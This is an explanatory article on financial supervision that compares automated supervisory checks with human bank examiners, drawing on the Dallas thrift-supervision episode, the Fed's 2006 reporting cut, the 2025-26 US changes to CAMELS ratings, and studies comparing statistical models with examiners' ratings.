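# Automated regulatory checks and human examiners: what happened in financial supervision, and what it suggests for AI evaluations

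## How supervision works, with examiners and with automated checks

In financial supervision, public authorities such as central banks, banking supervisors and securities regulators check that banks, insurers, brokers and other financial firms follow the rules that apply to them and can pay what they owe. These authorities have long relied on examiners, officials who assess a firm by reading its files and questioning its staff. They now also run a lot of software that collects firms' data, tests it for errors, scores firms for risk and scans trading for signs of abuse. This software is usually called suptech, short for supervisory technology, a word that the Monetary Authority of Singapore coined in 2017. How the software performs alongside examiners, or without them, also matters to people who assess AI models, because they depend heavily on automated tests.

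### What an examiner does

In *Making suptech work*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) study, Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues (2025) follow the economist David Llewellyn in describing supervision as delegation. Checking a financial firm is expensive for any one customer, and each would be tempted to leave it to others, so customers in effect delegate it to an authority that has the expertise and can spread the cost.

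The authority's most thorough tool is the on-site inspection, in which examiners visit the firm and have access to individual files, systems and staff. Before the visit, the team asks the bank for a list of its loans, its internal audit reports and its board minutes, and picks a sample of loans to read. At the bank, an examiner reviews the file for each sampled loan, including the borrower's accounts, the payment record and the valuation of any property securing the loan. If the borrower has stopped paying or looks unlikely to repay, the loan counts as non-performing, and the bank has to make a provision for it, setting money aside against the expected loss. Provisions reduce profit and capital, so a bank has a reason to classify a doubtful loan as sound.

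Examiners then interview the bank's staff. They might ask a loan officer why a loan went over the limit, ask the risk manager to say who approved it, and compare the answers with each other and with the bank's written policy. At the end, the team writes a report, tells the bank what to fix and, in many countries, gives it a confidential supervisory rating. The American rating, CAMELS, grades capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners have to use judgement to grade management, because the balance sheet doesn't show it.

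Inspections are slow and cover only a sample, and their findings become outdated. Between visits the authority relies on off-site monitoring, in which people, software or both assess the firm from the data it reports. Firms must send this data on a schedule and in a set format, which is called regulatory reporting. Analysts compare each bank with its own past and with similar banks. Off-site monitoring covers every firm at once, at low cost, and can detect deterioration months before the next visit, but it depends on data that the firms themselves produce.

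### From the bank's ledger to a decision

Suppose a bank has lent money to a builder who can no longer pay. The bank lends the builder a little more rather than admit this, and the builder uses the new money to pay the interest on the old loan. The bank's ledger now shows the loan as up to date.

At the end of the quarter, the bank's reporting software adds up the ledger, fills in the template and sends it to the supervisor. The supervisor's validation rules then test automatically whether the report is complete and internally consistent. They check, for example, that every required field holds a number, that the loan categories add up to the total, and that the opening balance matches last quarter's closing balance. The builder's loan passes all of these tests, because validation rules cannot show that a report is true.

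Next a model or a simple threshold checks for patterns that have meant trouble before, such as fast growth in loans to builders or provisions well below those of similar banks. If the score crosses a cut-off, the system automatically raises an alert for an analyst to review. The analyst can close the alert, question the bank or send examiners. Unless examiners are sent, nobody is likely to open the builder's file and notice which loan paid for which.

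Amstad (2025), the chair of the Swiss supervisor FINMA, gives these stages colours in the speech *SupTech*. A yellow flag comes from broad screening and is only a starting point. It turns red when it becomes a concrete suspicion that staff investigate in detail, and black when the authority gathers evidence for enforcement. Software can help at every stage, but the standard of proof rises with each one, so a score that justifies a phone call would not be enough evidence in court.

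The chain can break at any step. The bank can send false data, the model may not include the pattern that would reveal the problem, someone can set the cut-off too high, or a tired analyst can close the alert. Each failure produces a miss, a real problem that the check did not flag or that nobody followed up, and these failures look much alike from outside.

### Replacing examiners, directing them, adding coverage

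Authorities use software in three ways that call for different tests of success.

Software can replace the examiner, making the assessment without anyone visiting the firm or reading the files. Its findings should then be compared with what an examiner would have found. Full replacement is rare, and software usually takes over only a task. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, in a report for S&P Global written jointly with a suptech firm, describe how the Italian securities regulator CONSOB cut the time for checking sustainability claims in a green bond's disclosures from four hours to ten minutes. A person still uses the result. Replacement is less visible when an authority inspects firms less often because the reported data looks reassuring.

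Software can also select what examiners look at. Brazil's automated early-warning system for banks does this, as does a tool that FINMA is developing for the documents its staff must read before an inspection. In the FINMA tool, one AI model, trained on the patterns of past inspections, proposes passages worth a closer look, a second model checks each proposal against the text, and only the proposals that pass reach the supervisor (Amstad 2026, *The Global State of SupTech*). The tool is still a proof of concept, and it makes no decisions. Because an examiner makes the finding, a false positive (an alert on something that turns out to be in order) leads only to some extra reading or an unnecessary trip. The danger is that examiners may miss problems in files they no longer open because the software ranked them low.

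Software can also examine things that no examiner ever covered, such as every order on a stock exchange as it arrives. FINMA has a heat map that shows the full order book for each security on a Swiss exchange throughout the trading session. Its analysts use the map to spot "spoofing", in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to mislead others about demand. Without the software there would be no check at all, so even a mediocre one may be worth having, provided the authority does not fund it by cutting something better.

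The use of an automated system can change without anybody changing its code. For example, an authority might buy a risk score to direct its examiners, but if its budget then shrinks and it stops visiting low-scoring firms, the score replaces examiners at those firms.

### How far authorities have gone

Most figures on adoption come from questionnaires that the authorities fill in themselves. The widest-reaching is the *State of SupTech Report 2024* (2024) from Cambridge SupTech Lab, a research group at the University of Cambridge, which heard from 139 authorities in 100 countries for the full report. The lab's newsletter, *The SupTech Pulse bi-weekly newsletter*, put the number of authorities with live suptech at 171, up from 54 in 2022. *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers* (Wellington and Resch, 2025) reports that the following year's edition raised the count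 to 197. The count of 171 can exceed the 139 respondents because the report draws on 228 authorities that took part over three years, so some of the growth since 2022 probably reflects more authorities answering.

Authorities can have automated tools without depending on them. Gambacorta and colleagues used the 2024 survey data for 112 authorities to sort their projects into three stages: proofs of concept, which explore whether an idea is feasible; working prototypes; and deployed tools that staff use. The average authority had deployed tools for 6.9 of 104 possible uses. Many had deployed none, and the most active had deployed tools for 45. Five of the 76 authorities that answered the questions on AI (6.6%) had fully deployed it. Prenio (2024), in *Peering through the hype*, asked 32 authorities whether any of their suptech tools had become critical, meaning that some part of supervision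 could not run without it, and 53% had such a tool.

Supervisors use these tools mostly for clerical work. The trade publication Central Banking, in *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation*, found in its 2025 benchmark that 21 of 33 institutions used suptech, nearly all of them to collect and validate data and 81% to analyse it. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* found that AI use rose from 24.2% of institutions in the 2025 benchmark to about 74% in 2026, when 25.7% of 35 institutions had no AI in use. Fernández and colleagues, drawing on a December 2025 survey of 148 supervisors, give far lower figures for generative AI, the kind that writes text: 2% had sustained deployment, 16% limited deployment and another 16% pilots. Both sets of figures can be right, because Central Banking counts an institution as a user if its staff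 summarise documents with a chatbot, and summarising was the most common use it found. *Starting with the basics* (2025), a BIS stocktake, likewise found that most generative AI already in use for supervision did basic document processing.

Full replacement of examiners is rare, and few authorities say they want it. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) surveyed 49 authorities in 2025, and Amstad reports that 4% rated cutting headcount a high or critical priority, against 91% for efficiency and effectiveness. Authorities would probably give these answers even if they planned to replace examiners, since their own staff read them. The deployment figures are better evidence, because software that mainly checks forms and summarizes documents cannot run an inspection.

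Supervisors are enthusiastic about suptech tools, but the evidence that the tools find more problems is weaker. In the early results from the Cambridge survey, 82% of respondents called suptech effective in helping them detect and mitigate risks. When Prenio asked authorities how they judged a tool's success, almost all of those that made such assessments looked at how much staff used it, and only a small minority counted the supervisory problems it had identified.

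### Why most alerts can be wrong

Counting problems found is hard because the thing a supervisor looks for is usually rare. Suppose 100 of a market's 100,000 accounts are abusive, and a check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 90 abusive accounts and 1,998 others, so only about 4% of the flagged accounts are abusive.

Suppose an automated check screens 100,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive. It catches 90 of the abusive accounts and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 99,900 honest accounts, or 1,998. The analysts therefore receive 2,088 alerts, of which 90, or about 4%, concern abusive accounts.

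The cause is the base rate, the share of accounts that are abusive, which here is one in a thousand. There are so many honest accounts that even a small error rate among them produces far more wrong alerts than right ones. Catching more abusers hardly helps. Even if the check caught all 100, fewer than 5% of its alerts would be right. Cutting the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags from 2% to 0.2% would leave about 290 alerts, of which 31% would be right. If one account in ten were abusive, 83% of the original check's alerts would be right. A vendor's accuracy figures are therefore of little use to an authority until it knows how common the problem is where it will use the tool.

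Still, 4% is not obviously bad. The 2,088 alerts contain 90 abusive accounts, whereas analysts who pulled the same number of accounts at random would expect to find two. Whether the alerts are worth reviewing depends on how much work that takes. At half an hour each, they would take 1,044 hours, about six months of one person's working time, and someone who has just closed twenty false alerts in a row may not read the next one carefully.

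The misses are a worse problem, because nobody at the authority knows that there were 100 abusive accounts. Analysts can measure false positives by counting how many alerts proved wrong. But the 10 misses are among the 97,912 accounts that the check passed, and a team would have to investigate nearly 10,000 of those at random to expect to find one.

### Judging whether a check works

Authorities rarely assign examiners to firms at random, so researchers look for cases where examiners or monitoring were added or removed for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. They usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose an authority closes a field office, and bad loans rise from 2% to 5% of lending at the banks it covered and from 2% to 3% at banks elsewhere. The increase is three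 percentage points in the first group and one in the second, so the estimated effect of the closure is two points. This estimate is valid only if bad loans would have changed by the same amount in both groups had the office stayed open. That assumption fails if a local slump began at the same time, or if the authority chose that office because its banks looked safe. Bad-loan figures can also mislead because examiners are often the people who uncover bad loans, so after they leave, the recorded share can fall while the true share rises.

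Studies of this kind exist for only some checks. For any check, four questions go a long way:

1. How much of the relevant activity does the check cover? A perfect test of reported loans is no test of loans that the bank left out.
2. Who produces the data? Numbers from an exchange or an independent sensor are harder to bend than numbers from the firm under assessment.
3. Can the supervised party adapt? A firm that learns the cut-off may change the measured figure and leave its conduct as it was.
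4. Who acts on the output, and do they have the time, the authority and the will? Prenio notes that supervisors' willingness to act is one thing suptech cannot help with.

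## What happened when US banks lost their examiners or their monitoring

Events in Texas and four nearby states in the 1980s provided an unusually clear test of the last of those questions, about who acts on a check's output. A regional supervisor of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, lost nearly all of its field staff while the thrifts went on sending in their reports. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), Kandrac and Schlusche, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, reconstructed what those thrifts did next. Thrifts took deposits and lent most of the money to home buyers. In 1980, thrifts nationwide held about a quarter of the assets of American deposit-taking institutions.

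### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised thrifts at the time, under a board in Washington. The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, and its office was in Little Rock. Texas had wanted the office in Dallas since the 1950s, but the Arkansas delegation in Congress blocked the move until its influence declined. The board approved the move in 1983, and it took place a few months later, in September. The relocation packages were meagre, and 37 of the supervision division's 48 employees resigned, including the chief. Most of the 11 who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants.

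The two remaining field agents divided the district's 550,000 square miles and nearly 500 thrifts between them. A few years later, people in the industry regarded three thrifts per supervisor as a normal maximum. The district bank's president had warned before the move that supervisory skills were hard to find in any job market, and a federal order to reduce staff then hampered recruitment.

The district mostly lost the judgement of its field agents, who visited thrifts, assessed their loans and managers, and pressed boards of directors to change course. Under this system the title "examiner" belonged to employees of the Washington board, who checked thrifts' financial statements for technical compliance. They did not judge what a thrift's loans were worth and could not tell it to set money aside against bad ones. Examinations per thrift also fell by 28% in the ninth district, while holding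 steady across the system as a whole. Most of the remaining examinations in the district lasted less than a day, where several days had been normal.

Every thrift still had to file a financial report with the Washington board, twice a year until the end of 1983 and every quarter after that. So reports from the ninth district started arriving more often just as the district lost the people who could follow up on them.

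### What the thrifts did

Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the ninth district with those in the rest of the contiguous United States, from the end of 1981 to the middle of 1985. They left out state-chartered thrifts because state rules varied. Federally chartered thrifts had the same capital requirement and the same limits on loans and investments in every district, so the two groups followed identical rules but differed in how closely supervisors watched them. Kandrac and Schlusche used difference-in-differences and adjusted for each thrift's usual level of risk, nationwide changes at each date, and local conditions such as unemployment and the size of the oil industry.

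Congress had recently allowed thrifts into riskier business than home loans. Kandrac and Schlusche measured risk as the share of assets in three kinds of it: loans on commercial property, loans to buy and develop land, and investments in subsidiaries that could do things the thrift itself could not. This share followed the same path in both groups in the year before the move, then rose sharply in the ninth district and stayed nearly flat elsewhere. The extra rise averaged about 5 percentage points over the period after the move in the simplest comparison, and about 3.5 with the adjustments for local conditions and thrift characteristics. It kept growing and had passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The ninth district's thrifts had begun with about 7.5% of their assets in this business, so by then the effect had nearly doubled it.

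They also grew 15% to 21% more than thrifts elsewhere, and their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, did not keep up. Their reported ratio of capital to assets rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points relative to other thrifts, but the rules let thrifts count some doubtful items as capital, including goodwill, appraised gains on property and losses they had postponed recognizing. Once Kandrac and Schlusche removed those items, the ratio had fallen by about one percentage point, a large drop for an industry whose tangible capital averaged under 1% of assets by the middle of the decade.

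An automated check on the headline capital ratio would therefore have shown these thrifts getting safer. A better check, designed by someone who knew what to look for, might have flagged them, because the reports they filed in 1984 also showed the doubtful items, the growth and the property loans. Kandrac and Schlusche found all of this in those reports decades later. But in 1984 there was almost nobody to respond to an alert.

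### Was it the supervision?

Manela (2018), in a discussion of *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, lists the usual obstacles to establishing cause: supervisors may watch risky banks more closely, and a bad economy can raise risk and reduce supervision at the same time. The stated reason for the move helps with both problems, because it was Dallas's airport rather than thrifts' risk or the economy. A federal report written beforehand also found that the district's thrifts neither clearly favoured nor clearly opposed the change.

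Oil could also explain the added risk, since the ninth district was oil country and Texas had a property boom. Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas, where oil was under 2% of the economy on average, with neighbouring Missouri, which had similarly little oil and a different supervisor. The Arkansas thrifts still took on more risk. Comparing the district with other big oil-producing states gave a similar result. The finding did not depend on Texas, because thrifts in the other four states behaved the same way. In an earlier version of *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) paired each of the district's 167 federal thrifts with its closest match elsewhere on age, size, capital, loans and deposits, and the estimates barely changed. The estimates also barely changed when the only comparison was the neighbouring Atlanta district, whose thrifts had started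 with nearly the same exposure to risky property.

The most persuasive test uses commercial banks, which could make the same property loans in the same towns but had different supervisors, who had not moved. Kandrac and Schlusche matched commercial banks to the thrifts on size, mortgage lending, deposits and capital, and found no effect on the commercial banks. If a regional boom explained the results for the thrifts, it should have affected the commercial banks too.

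### When examiners came back, and what the gap cost

At the start of 1986 the chairman of the Washington board called in the presidents of the other districts, who lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive examinations. San Francisco kept its staff at home because Californian thrifts were also in trouble. Many institutions had not had a comprehensive examination in two or three years. A supervisor who joined the district at the time later told the Senate that the number of examinations more than tripled from 1985. Enforcement actions rose by 76% over the previous year, and the district's staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice.

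The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the visiting examiners arrived. They had no prior knowledge of the individual thrifts, so capable outsiders with access to the files seem to have been enough to stop the growth. This is weaker evidence than the rise in risk after 1983, because the oil price collapsed in the same months and property lending in Texas would probably have slowed anyway. The main estimates end in June 1985, before the collapse, so they do not have this problem.

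Many of the thrifts later failed in the national savings and loan crisis. To estimate how many failures the gap in supervision added, Kandrac and Schlusche first estimated how risky property lending and doubtful capital affected the odds of failure at thrifts outside the ninth district. They excluded the district because some insolvent thrifts there had stayed open when there was no one to close them. They then applied the result to the extra risk the district's thrifts had taken. This implied 30% higher odds of failure, or a probability about 5 percentage points above the 26% elsewhere. They put this at roughly 24 additional failures, costing the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion, or more than $10 billion in 2018 money. They call the calculation naive. The count of 24 also appears to apply the 5 points to all of the nearly 500 thrifts in the district, although the estimates came from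 federally chartered ones.

Resolving a failed thrift in the ninth district also cost the fund 30 percentage points more of the thrift's assets than elsewhere, after adjusting for its condition and the local economy. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, the published version, attribute this to insolvent thrifts staying open longer and to more of their bad assets ending up with the fund because no buyer would take them. In the 2018 draft, failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as others to have been below the minimum capital requirement a full year before they failed. Thrifts reported their capital every quarter, so these were known breaches that went unaddressed for a year or more.

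How far this applies to banks today is debatable. Thrifts in 1983 had new freedoms, hardly any capital and depositors who didn't worry because they were insured, so they had a strong incentive to gamble once supervision lapsed. On the other hand, their supervisor had a poor reputation even before the move. Kandrac and Schlusche, quoted in Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020), argue that if removing the country's weakest supervisor did this much damage, modern supervisors probably restrain banks too.

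### Cutting the reports and keeping the examiners

In 2006 the Federal Reserve (the Fed) reduced the reporting it required of small bank holding companies, which are companies that own one or more banks. The banks themselves kept their federal supervisors. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2019) used this change to estimate what off-site monitoring is worth.

Larger holding companies send the Fed a consolidated statement every quarter, currently 65 pages long. Fed staff use it to calculate ratios, rank each company against others of similar size, and flag the ones that look distressed, and they use the results to guide inspections. Small companies file an eight-page annual statement that covers only the parent. In March 2006 the Fed raised the threshold for filing the longer statement from $150 million in assets to $500 million. About 1,300 companies stopped filing it, and the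 number of companies in two of the Fed's comparison groups fell from 1,425 to 172.

Bisetti compared 108 listed companies just below the new line with 100 just above it, with assets of up to $850 million, from 2004 to 2007. Companies could not shrink to qualify, because the exemption depended on their assets in June 2005 and the Fed didn't announce the change until that November. Relative to the larger companies, those that lost monitoring saw a 1% fall in Tobin's q (the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts) and a 7% fall in market-to-book (the same ratio for the shareholders' stake alone).

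The two falls are the same loss measured in two ways. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets in its accounts, with $90 funded by depositors and lenders and $10 by shareholders. If the stock market values the shares at $17.50, market-to-book is 1.75 and Tobin's q is 1.075, close to the averages in Bisetti's sample. If the shares then drop 7%, to about $16.30, the value of the whole bank falls roughly 1%, from $107.50 to about $106.30.

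Shareholders lost when the Fed reduced its monitoring, even though banks often complain about the burden of reporting. Bisetti's explanation is that managers know more about a bank than its owners do and can use that to their own advantage, and the Fed's checks on the accounts had made this harder. After the change, the less-monitored companies spent 25% more on professional fees, and notes to their accounts indicate that most of this money went on consultants for internal controls. The owners were therefore paying for some private checking to replace the Fed's, but the companies still lost value.

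Managers also seem to have used the extra freedom. When interbank lending rates jumped in August 2007, funding costs rose more for the smaller companies than for those above the line. The smaller companies responded by reducing their loan-loss provisions where accounting rules gave them discretion, which supported their reported profits. Economists call this earnings management. As with the thrifts' capital, part of the deterioration was in how honestly the companies reported their finances.

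Some companies below the threshold kept filing the long form voluntarily, and they lost about as much value as the rest. Bisetti concludes that the Fed's attention mattered and that publishing the figures did not make up for losing it. This fits the ninth district, where full reports did little good once nobody followed up on them.

The estimates for the two episodes measure different harms, so their sizes are not comparable. Bisetti's estimate reflects how investors valued 208 companies that held about 1% of the banking system's assets. Changes in the companies' risk or lending do not explain the loss of value. Nothing like the thrifts' rush into property followed, possibly because examiners were still visiting the banks.

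Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied a less drastic change, the opening and closing of supervisors' field offices. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's summary of the 2016 working paper, banks farther from their supervisor carry more debt relative to capital and are more likely to fail. Banks file the same reports regardless of distance, so distance presumably matters because it makes visits and conversations rarer. Closures are not random, though, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the move to Dallas. Most of the other research that Kandrac and Schlusche review points the same way. Rezende and Wu, for example, found that banks examined more often had fewer loan losses. Agarwal and colleagues, a partial exception, found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient supervisors were.

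### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The United States is now reducing its supervisory staff and the range of things they assess. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told staff that the supervision and regulation division at the Board in Washington would shrink by about 30%, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. That figure excludes the regional Reserve Banks, where most of the Fed's examiners work. Bowman finished reorganizing the division in June, according to *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Fed is also regrouping supervision into five regions with one leader in charge, and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards.

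Two other federal agencies are narrowing what examiners look at. In August 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted rules that direct examiners to material financial risks and limit reviews of a bank's past conduct (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

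The biggest change in scope concerns the CAMELS rating, which runs from 1, the best, to 5. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), where federal agencies and state supervisors agree common standards, published its proposal in the Federal Register (2026) on 19 May. The proposal would end the "special consideration" that examiners give the management grade when they set a bank's overall rating. Examiners would generally grade management 3 or worse only if weak risk management had resulted in material financial risk, with exceptions for unreliable reporting, a failure to safeguard assets and serious breaches of the law. They would stop grading the depth of the management team, its succession plans, and its response to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. They could consider something outside the listed factors only in exceptional circumstances or because of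 a change in business practices, and would have to explain why in writing.

The agencies give several reasons. They analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that the management grade had influenced the overall rating more than any other component, particularly in recent years. Downgraded banks lend less, so in the agencies' view a downgrade over paperwork that doesn't threaten the bank can reduce credit to the economy without improving safety. They also argue that attention to process may have kept the ratings from reflecting real financial risks.

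The history of the thrifts gives this argument some support. In the early 1980s, Washington examiners focused on technical compliance and paid little attention to whether a thrift was sound, much like the habit the agencies say they want to break. But the same history raises a problem for a rating that relies more on measured financial condition. The ninth district's reported capital was improving while its real capital fell, and the people who might have discovered this were those whose job was to judge loans and managers. A bank that ignores its auditors may also look sound on every ratio for years.

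In the same notice, the agencies acknowledge that managers may neglect risk controls that no longer affect ratings, that delays in fixing problems could lead to losses, and that the ratings could become less informative, though they think this last outcome unlikely. They cite research finding that existing ratings have predicted bank failure better than balance-sheet figures alone. They expect the costs to be modest.

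Critics disagree about what is wrong with the proposed CAMELS changes. Rossi (2026) argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that less scrutiny of management would make regulators miss clear signs of future trouble. Campbell (2026) reports in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and supervisors objected that "material financial risk" was not defined precisely enough. The ambiguity matters because an examiner with a bad feeling about a bank will have to argue that the feeling meets the threshold. The banking industry wanted the agencies to go further, with tighter limits on downgrades and possibly no management grade, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*.

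On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026) announced its final revisions to the CAMELS rating system and recommended that its members adopt them, though they are not required to. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will use the old system until it has adopted a new one (Newsroom America, *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*, 2026).

The agencies do not offer automated monitoring in any of these announcements as a replacement for the work examiners will stop doing. The FFIEC justifies its changes by citing sharper focus, clearer expectations and lower compliance costs, without relying on software. Banks will still file reports, so if fewer examiners visit and those who do consider less, supervision will depend more on reported data, whether or not anyone planned it.

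Ratings will be a poor guide to whether this works. The Fed had already revised its separate system for rating large banks, and Campbell (2026) reports in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, sharply more than in 2024. We can't tell from the percentage alone whether the banks improved or the Fed changed what it takes to pass.

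Failures would be better evidence, but they take years to appear. The thrifts' risky lending rose within months of the move to Dallas, while Kandrac and Schlusche had to count failures up to the early 1990s to see the damage. Comparison groups will also be scarcer this time, because the new ratings are meant for the whole country, whereas the ninth district could be compared with eleven others that had the same rules and kept their staff. Researchers may still get some natural experiments. The agencies will probably adopt the ratings on different dates, and higher size thresholds would put similar banks on opposite sides of a cutoff, as the Fed's decision did in 2006.

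## Bank examiners against a statistical model in the United States

If American supervision is going to depend more on reported data, it matters how well that data can substitute for an examiner's work. Researchers can test this because supervisors have both examiners' ratings and the accounts that the same banks file every quarter. A statistical model can use the accounts to predict which banks will fail, and enough American banks have failed for researchers to compare the model's accuracy with the examiners'.

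### How quickly a rating goes stale

Cole and Gunther (1998), in *Predicting Bank Failures*, compared examiners' ratings with a statistical model as predictors of failure, extending their earlier comparison in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (1995). In the late 1980s, when banks were failing in large numbers, many went several years without an on-site examination, and Cole and Gunther wanted to know how long a rating stayed useful.

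Their model used seven figures from each bank's accounts, all measured against its assets. Four were equity capital, net income, holdings of securities, and large certificates of deposit, a kind of funding that banks can lose quickly. The other three were signs of trouble: loans more than 90 days late, loans on which the bank had stopped counting interest as income, and foreclosed property. Cole and Gunther used the figures for the end of 1985, and the record of which banks failed between April 1986 and March 1988, to estimate how each figure was related to the odds of failure. They then used the model and the figures for the end of 1987 to rank banks by their risk of failing in the two years from April 1988.

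Cole and Gunther also ranked the same banks by the examiners' overall ratings, breaking ties with the average of the component grades. Of the 9,880 banks whose ratings they had, 244 failed during the test period. The examiners' ranking beat the model's only when the rating came from an examination in the previous two quarters. By the third quarter after an examination, the model tended to predict failures better. Many of the ratings were a year old or more, so the model did substantially better overall.

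A rating describes a bank as of the date of the accounts the examiner used, and it stays in force until the next examination. Suppose examiners give a bank a 2 in March, and the biggest property developers it lends to stop paying in June. If the bank reports honestly, its next two sets of accounts will show late loans and lower income, and the model's score will worsen each time, but the rating will still be a 2.

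The comparison was somewhat unfair to the examiners, because their ratings were not designed to forecast failure. Examiners also try to prevent the failures they foresee, and each one they prevent looks like a false alarm. The model had the advantage of learning from a decade with many bank failures. Cole and Gunther thought a model like theirs needs 50 to 100 failures to learn from, and the country had only 43 in 1993 and 11 in 1994. They recommended such models as a complement to examinations, because only periodic examinations can keep banks' accounts accurate.

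Supervisors have used statistical models to help plan bank examinations. The Fed introduced one in 1993, and *Early warning models for bank supervision*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes supervisors using model scores to bring visits forward and to send more experienced examiners to troubled banks. Newer algorithms have made little difference. *Forecasting High-Risk Composite CAMELS Ratings* (Gaul, Jones and Uysal, 2019) tested five machine-learning models on ratings from 1984 to 2015 and found that the standard logit model, a decades-old formula for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, came close enough to be adequate. The models predicted examiners' bad ratings rather than bank failures, so a perfect score would only have meant agreeing with the examiners.

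### Where examiners departed from the model

The Fed's examiners also rate bank holding companies, on a separate five-point scale. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked how much of these ratings a model could predict and what the examiners added. They used confidential records of 25,245 examinations of 2,593 holding companies from 2005 to 2023. About four in five ratings were a 1 or a 2.

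Their basic model uses six facts about a company: its previous rating, its size, its return on assets, and its equity, loans and securities as shares of its assets. It explains 72.5% of the variation in ratings overall and 67.6% for listed companies. Adding 23 more accounting ratios raises the figure for listed companies to 70.2%, and five stock-market measures raise it to 71.0%. Beyhaghi and colleagues put the overall range at 70% to 80%.

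Much of the model's predictive power comes from the previous rating. If two companies have the same accounts but one was rated a full grade worse last time, the model predicts that its new rating will be about 0.7 of a grade worse. The previous rating is confidential and was produced by an examiner. The 70% to 80% therefore measures how predictable examiners' ratings are when their previous ratings are known. A model without examiners' ratings to learn from would do worse, by an unknown amount.

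Beyhaghi and colleagues then rounded each prediction to a whole grade and subtracted it from the examiner's actual rating. If the model predicts 2.3, which rounds to 2, and the examiner gives a 3, the examiner was one grade tougher than predicted. The gap averaged 0.219 of a grade, ignoring direction. Because each gap is a whole number of grades, examiners must have agreed with the rounded prediction at least 78% of the time.

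Examiners departed from the model more when they were in a better position to learn things that were not in the accounts:

- **On-site work.** The average gap was 0.027 of a grade smaller when examiners worked off-site, a reduction of 12%.
- **Distance.** It was 0.033 smaller, or 15%, when the examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the company than when it was within 25 miles.
- **Ownership.** It was 0.042 smaller, or about a fifth, at listed companies than at privately held ones. Working off-site brought examiners closer to the model at private companies but made almost no difference at listed ones, about which investors and analysts already produce plenty of information.

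The effect of off-site work was largest from 2020 to 2023, when the pandemic kept examiners away from banks for long periods. It was weak and statistically insignificant from 2009 to 2019. It also nearly disappeared when Beyhaghi and colleagues looked only at examinations where the company had a new examiner, while the effect of distance remained. They suspect that too few companies switched between on-site and off-site examinations for the test to detect an effect. If so, the evidence for visits comes mainly from comparing different companies, which supervisors may have had reasons to treat differently. However, they found that whether a company's previous examination was off-site did not predict the current gap, which counts against this concern.

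Ratings also depend on which examiner a company gets. For each examination, Beyhaghi and colleagues calculated how tough the examiner had been, relative to the model, at all the other companies the examiner rated. An examiner who was one grade tougher at other companies gave a rating about a quarter of a grade tougher at the one being examined. A company's previous rating did not predict how tough its next examiner would be, so tough examiners were not going to weaker companies. A model is more consistent because it gives the same score to two companies with identical accounts and histories.

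Examiners also tend to become tougher or more lenient at the same time. Ratings were most lenient during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when the average was 0.28 of a grade more lenient than the model predicted. The average was 0.08 tougher than predicted in 2014, after Congress had tightened bank regulation, and turned lenient again in the years before the bank failures of 2023. Beyhaghi and colleagues describe a pattern of leniency leading up to crises, but leniency peaked during the 2007 to 2009 crisis itself. Perhaps banks' accounts were collapsing faster than examiners updated their ratings. The model also applies one formula to all 19 years, and that formula may have fit the crisis badly. The paper's stability checks test whether the effects of distance and off-site work changed over time, but they don't establish whether the formula should have changed.

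### Is a different rating a better one?

A gap between an examiner's rating and the model's doesn't show that the examiner was right, because random ratings would also differ from the model's. But random ratings would produce the same gaps at distant companies as at nearby ones. The gaps varied with distance, which suggests that examiners were responding to something they learned. An examiner close to a bank may know its borrowers better, but may also be friendly with its chief executive.

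Tomy, of the University of Chicago, made the related objection, in a discussion of the research, that the gap mixes the examiner's private information and judgement with public facts that the model leaves out and with measurement error. Tomy suggested estimating everything in a single step rather than predicting the ratings and then analysing the gaps. Beyhaghi and colleagues do this in an appendix and get similar results, but a single step cannot separate these components either.

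Their main evidence that the gaps between actual and predicted ratings are informative is how companies changed over the following year. After a rating one grade tougher than predicted, a company's assets were 5.9% smaller, loans fell by 2.1 percentage points as a share of assets, and equity rose by 0.3 points from an average of 9.7%. When they adjusted for each examiner's usual toughness, the fall in assets was still 5.6%. They conclude that companies were responding to what examiners had discovered.

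The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A poor rating can restrict a company's dividends and mergers and lead supervisors to demand changes, so we would expect a company to shrink after a tough rating whether or not it deserved the rating.

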